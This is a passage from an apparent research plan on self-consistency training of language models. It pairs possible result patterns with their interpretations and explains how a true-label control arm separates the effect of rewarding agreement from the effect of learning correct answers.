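| Untouched coherence and accuracy up, calibration no worse | A real benefit, if the gain exceeds that of unselected self-training |
| Similar changes in every trained arm | An effect of fine-tuning as such |
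| Paraphrase agreement up, negation gap wider | A drift towards one fixed answer |
| Stable accuracy with fixed targets, falling accuracy with refreshed ones | Harm from feedback between rounds |
| Agreement up within runs but not between seeds | Chance decided which answers won |
| Coherence flat, a named fault up | A side effect that coherence tests miss |
| Advantage gone after ordinary fine-tuning | A temporary effect |

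A run can match different rows at different times. For example, coherence and accuracy might both rise for two rounds, then accuracy might fall while coherence stays high. The researchers should report a benefit at round two and harm by round five, because an average over the whole run would describe neither.

The true-label arm helps to explain any gain in coherence from consistency training. If training on true labels improves coherence just as much and accuracy more, a developer who has labels should use them. If consistency training leads to a larger improvement in coherence that wasn't trained directly, at matched confidence and with similar accuracy, then the extra gain comes from rewarding agreement rather than from learning more correct answers.
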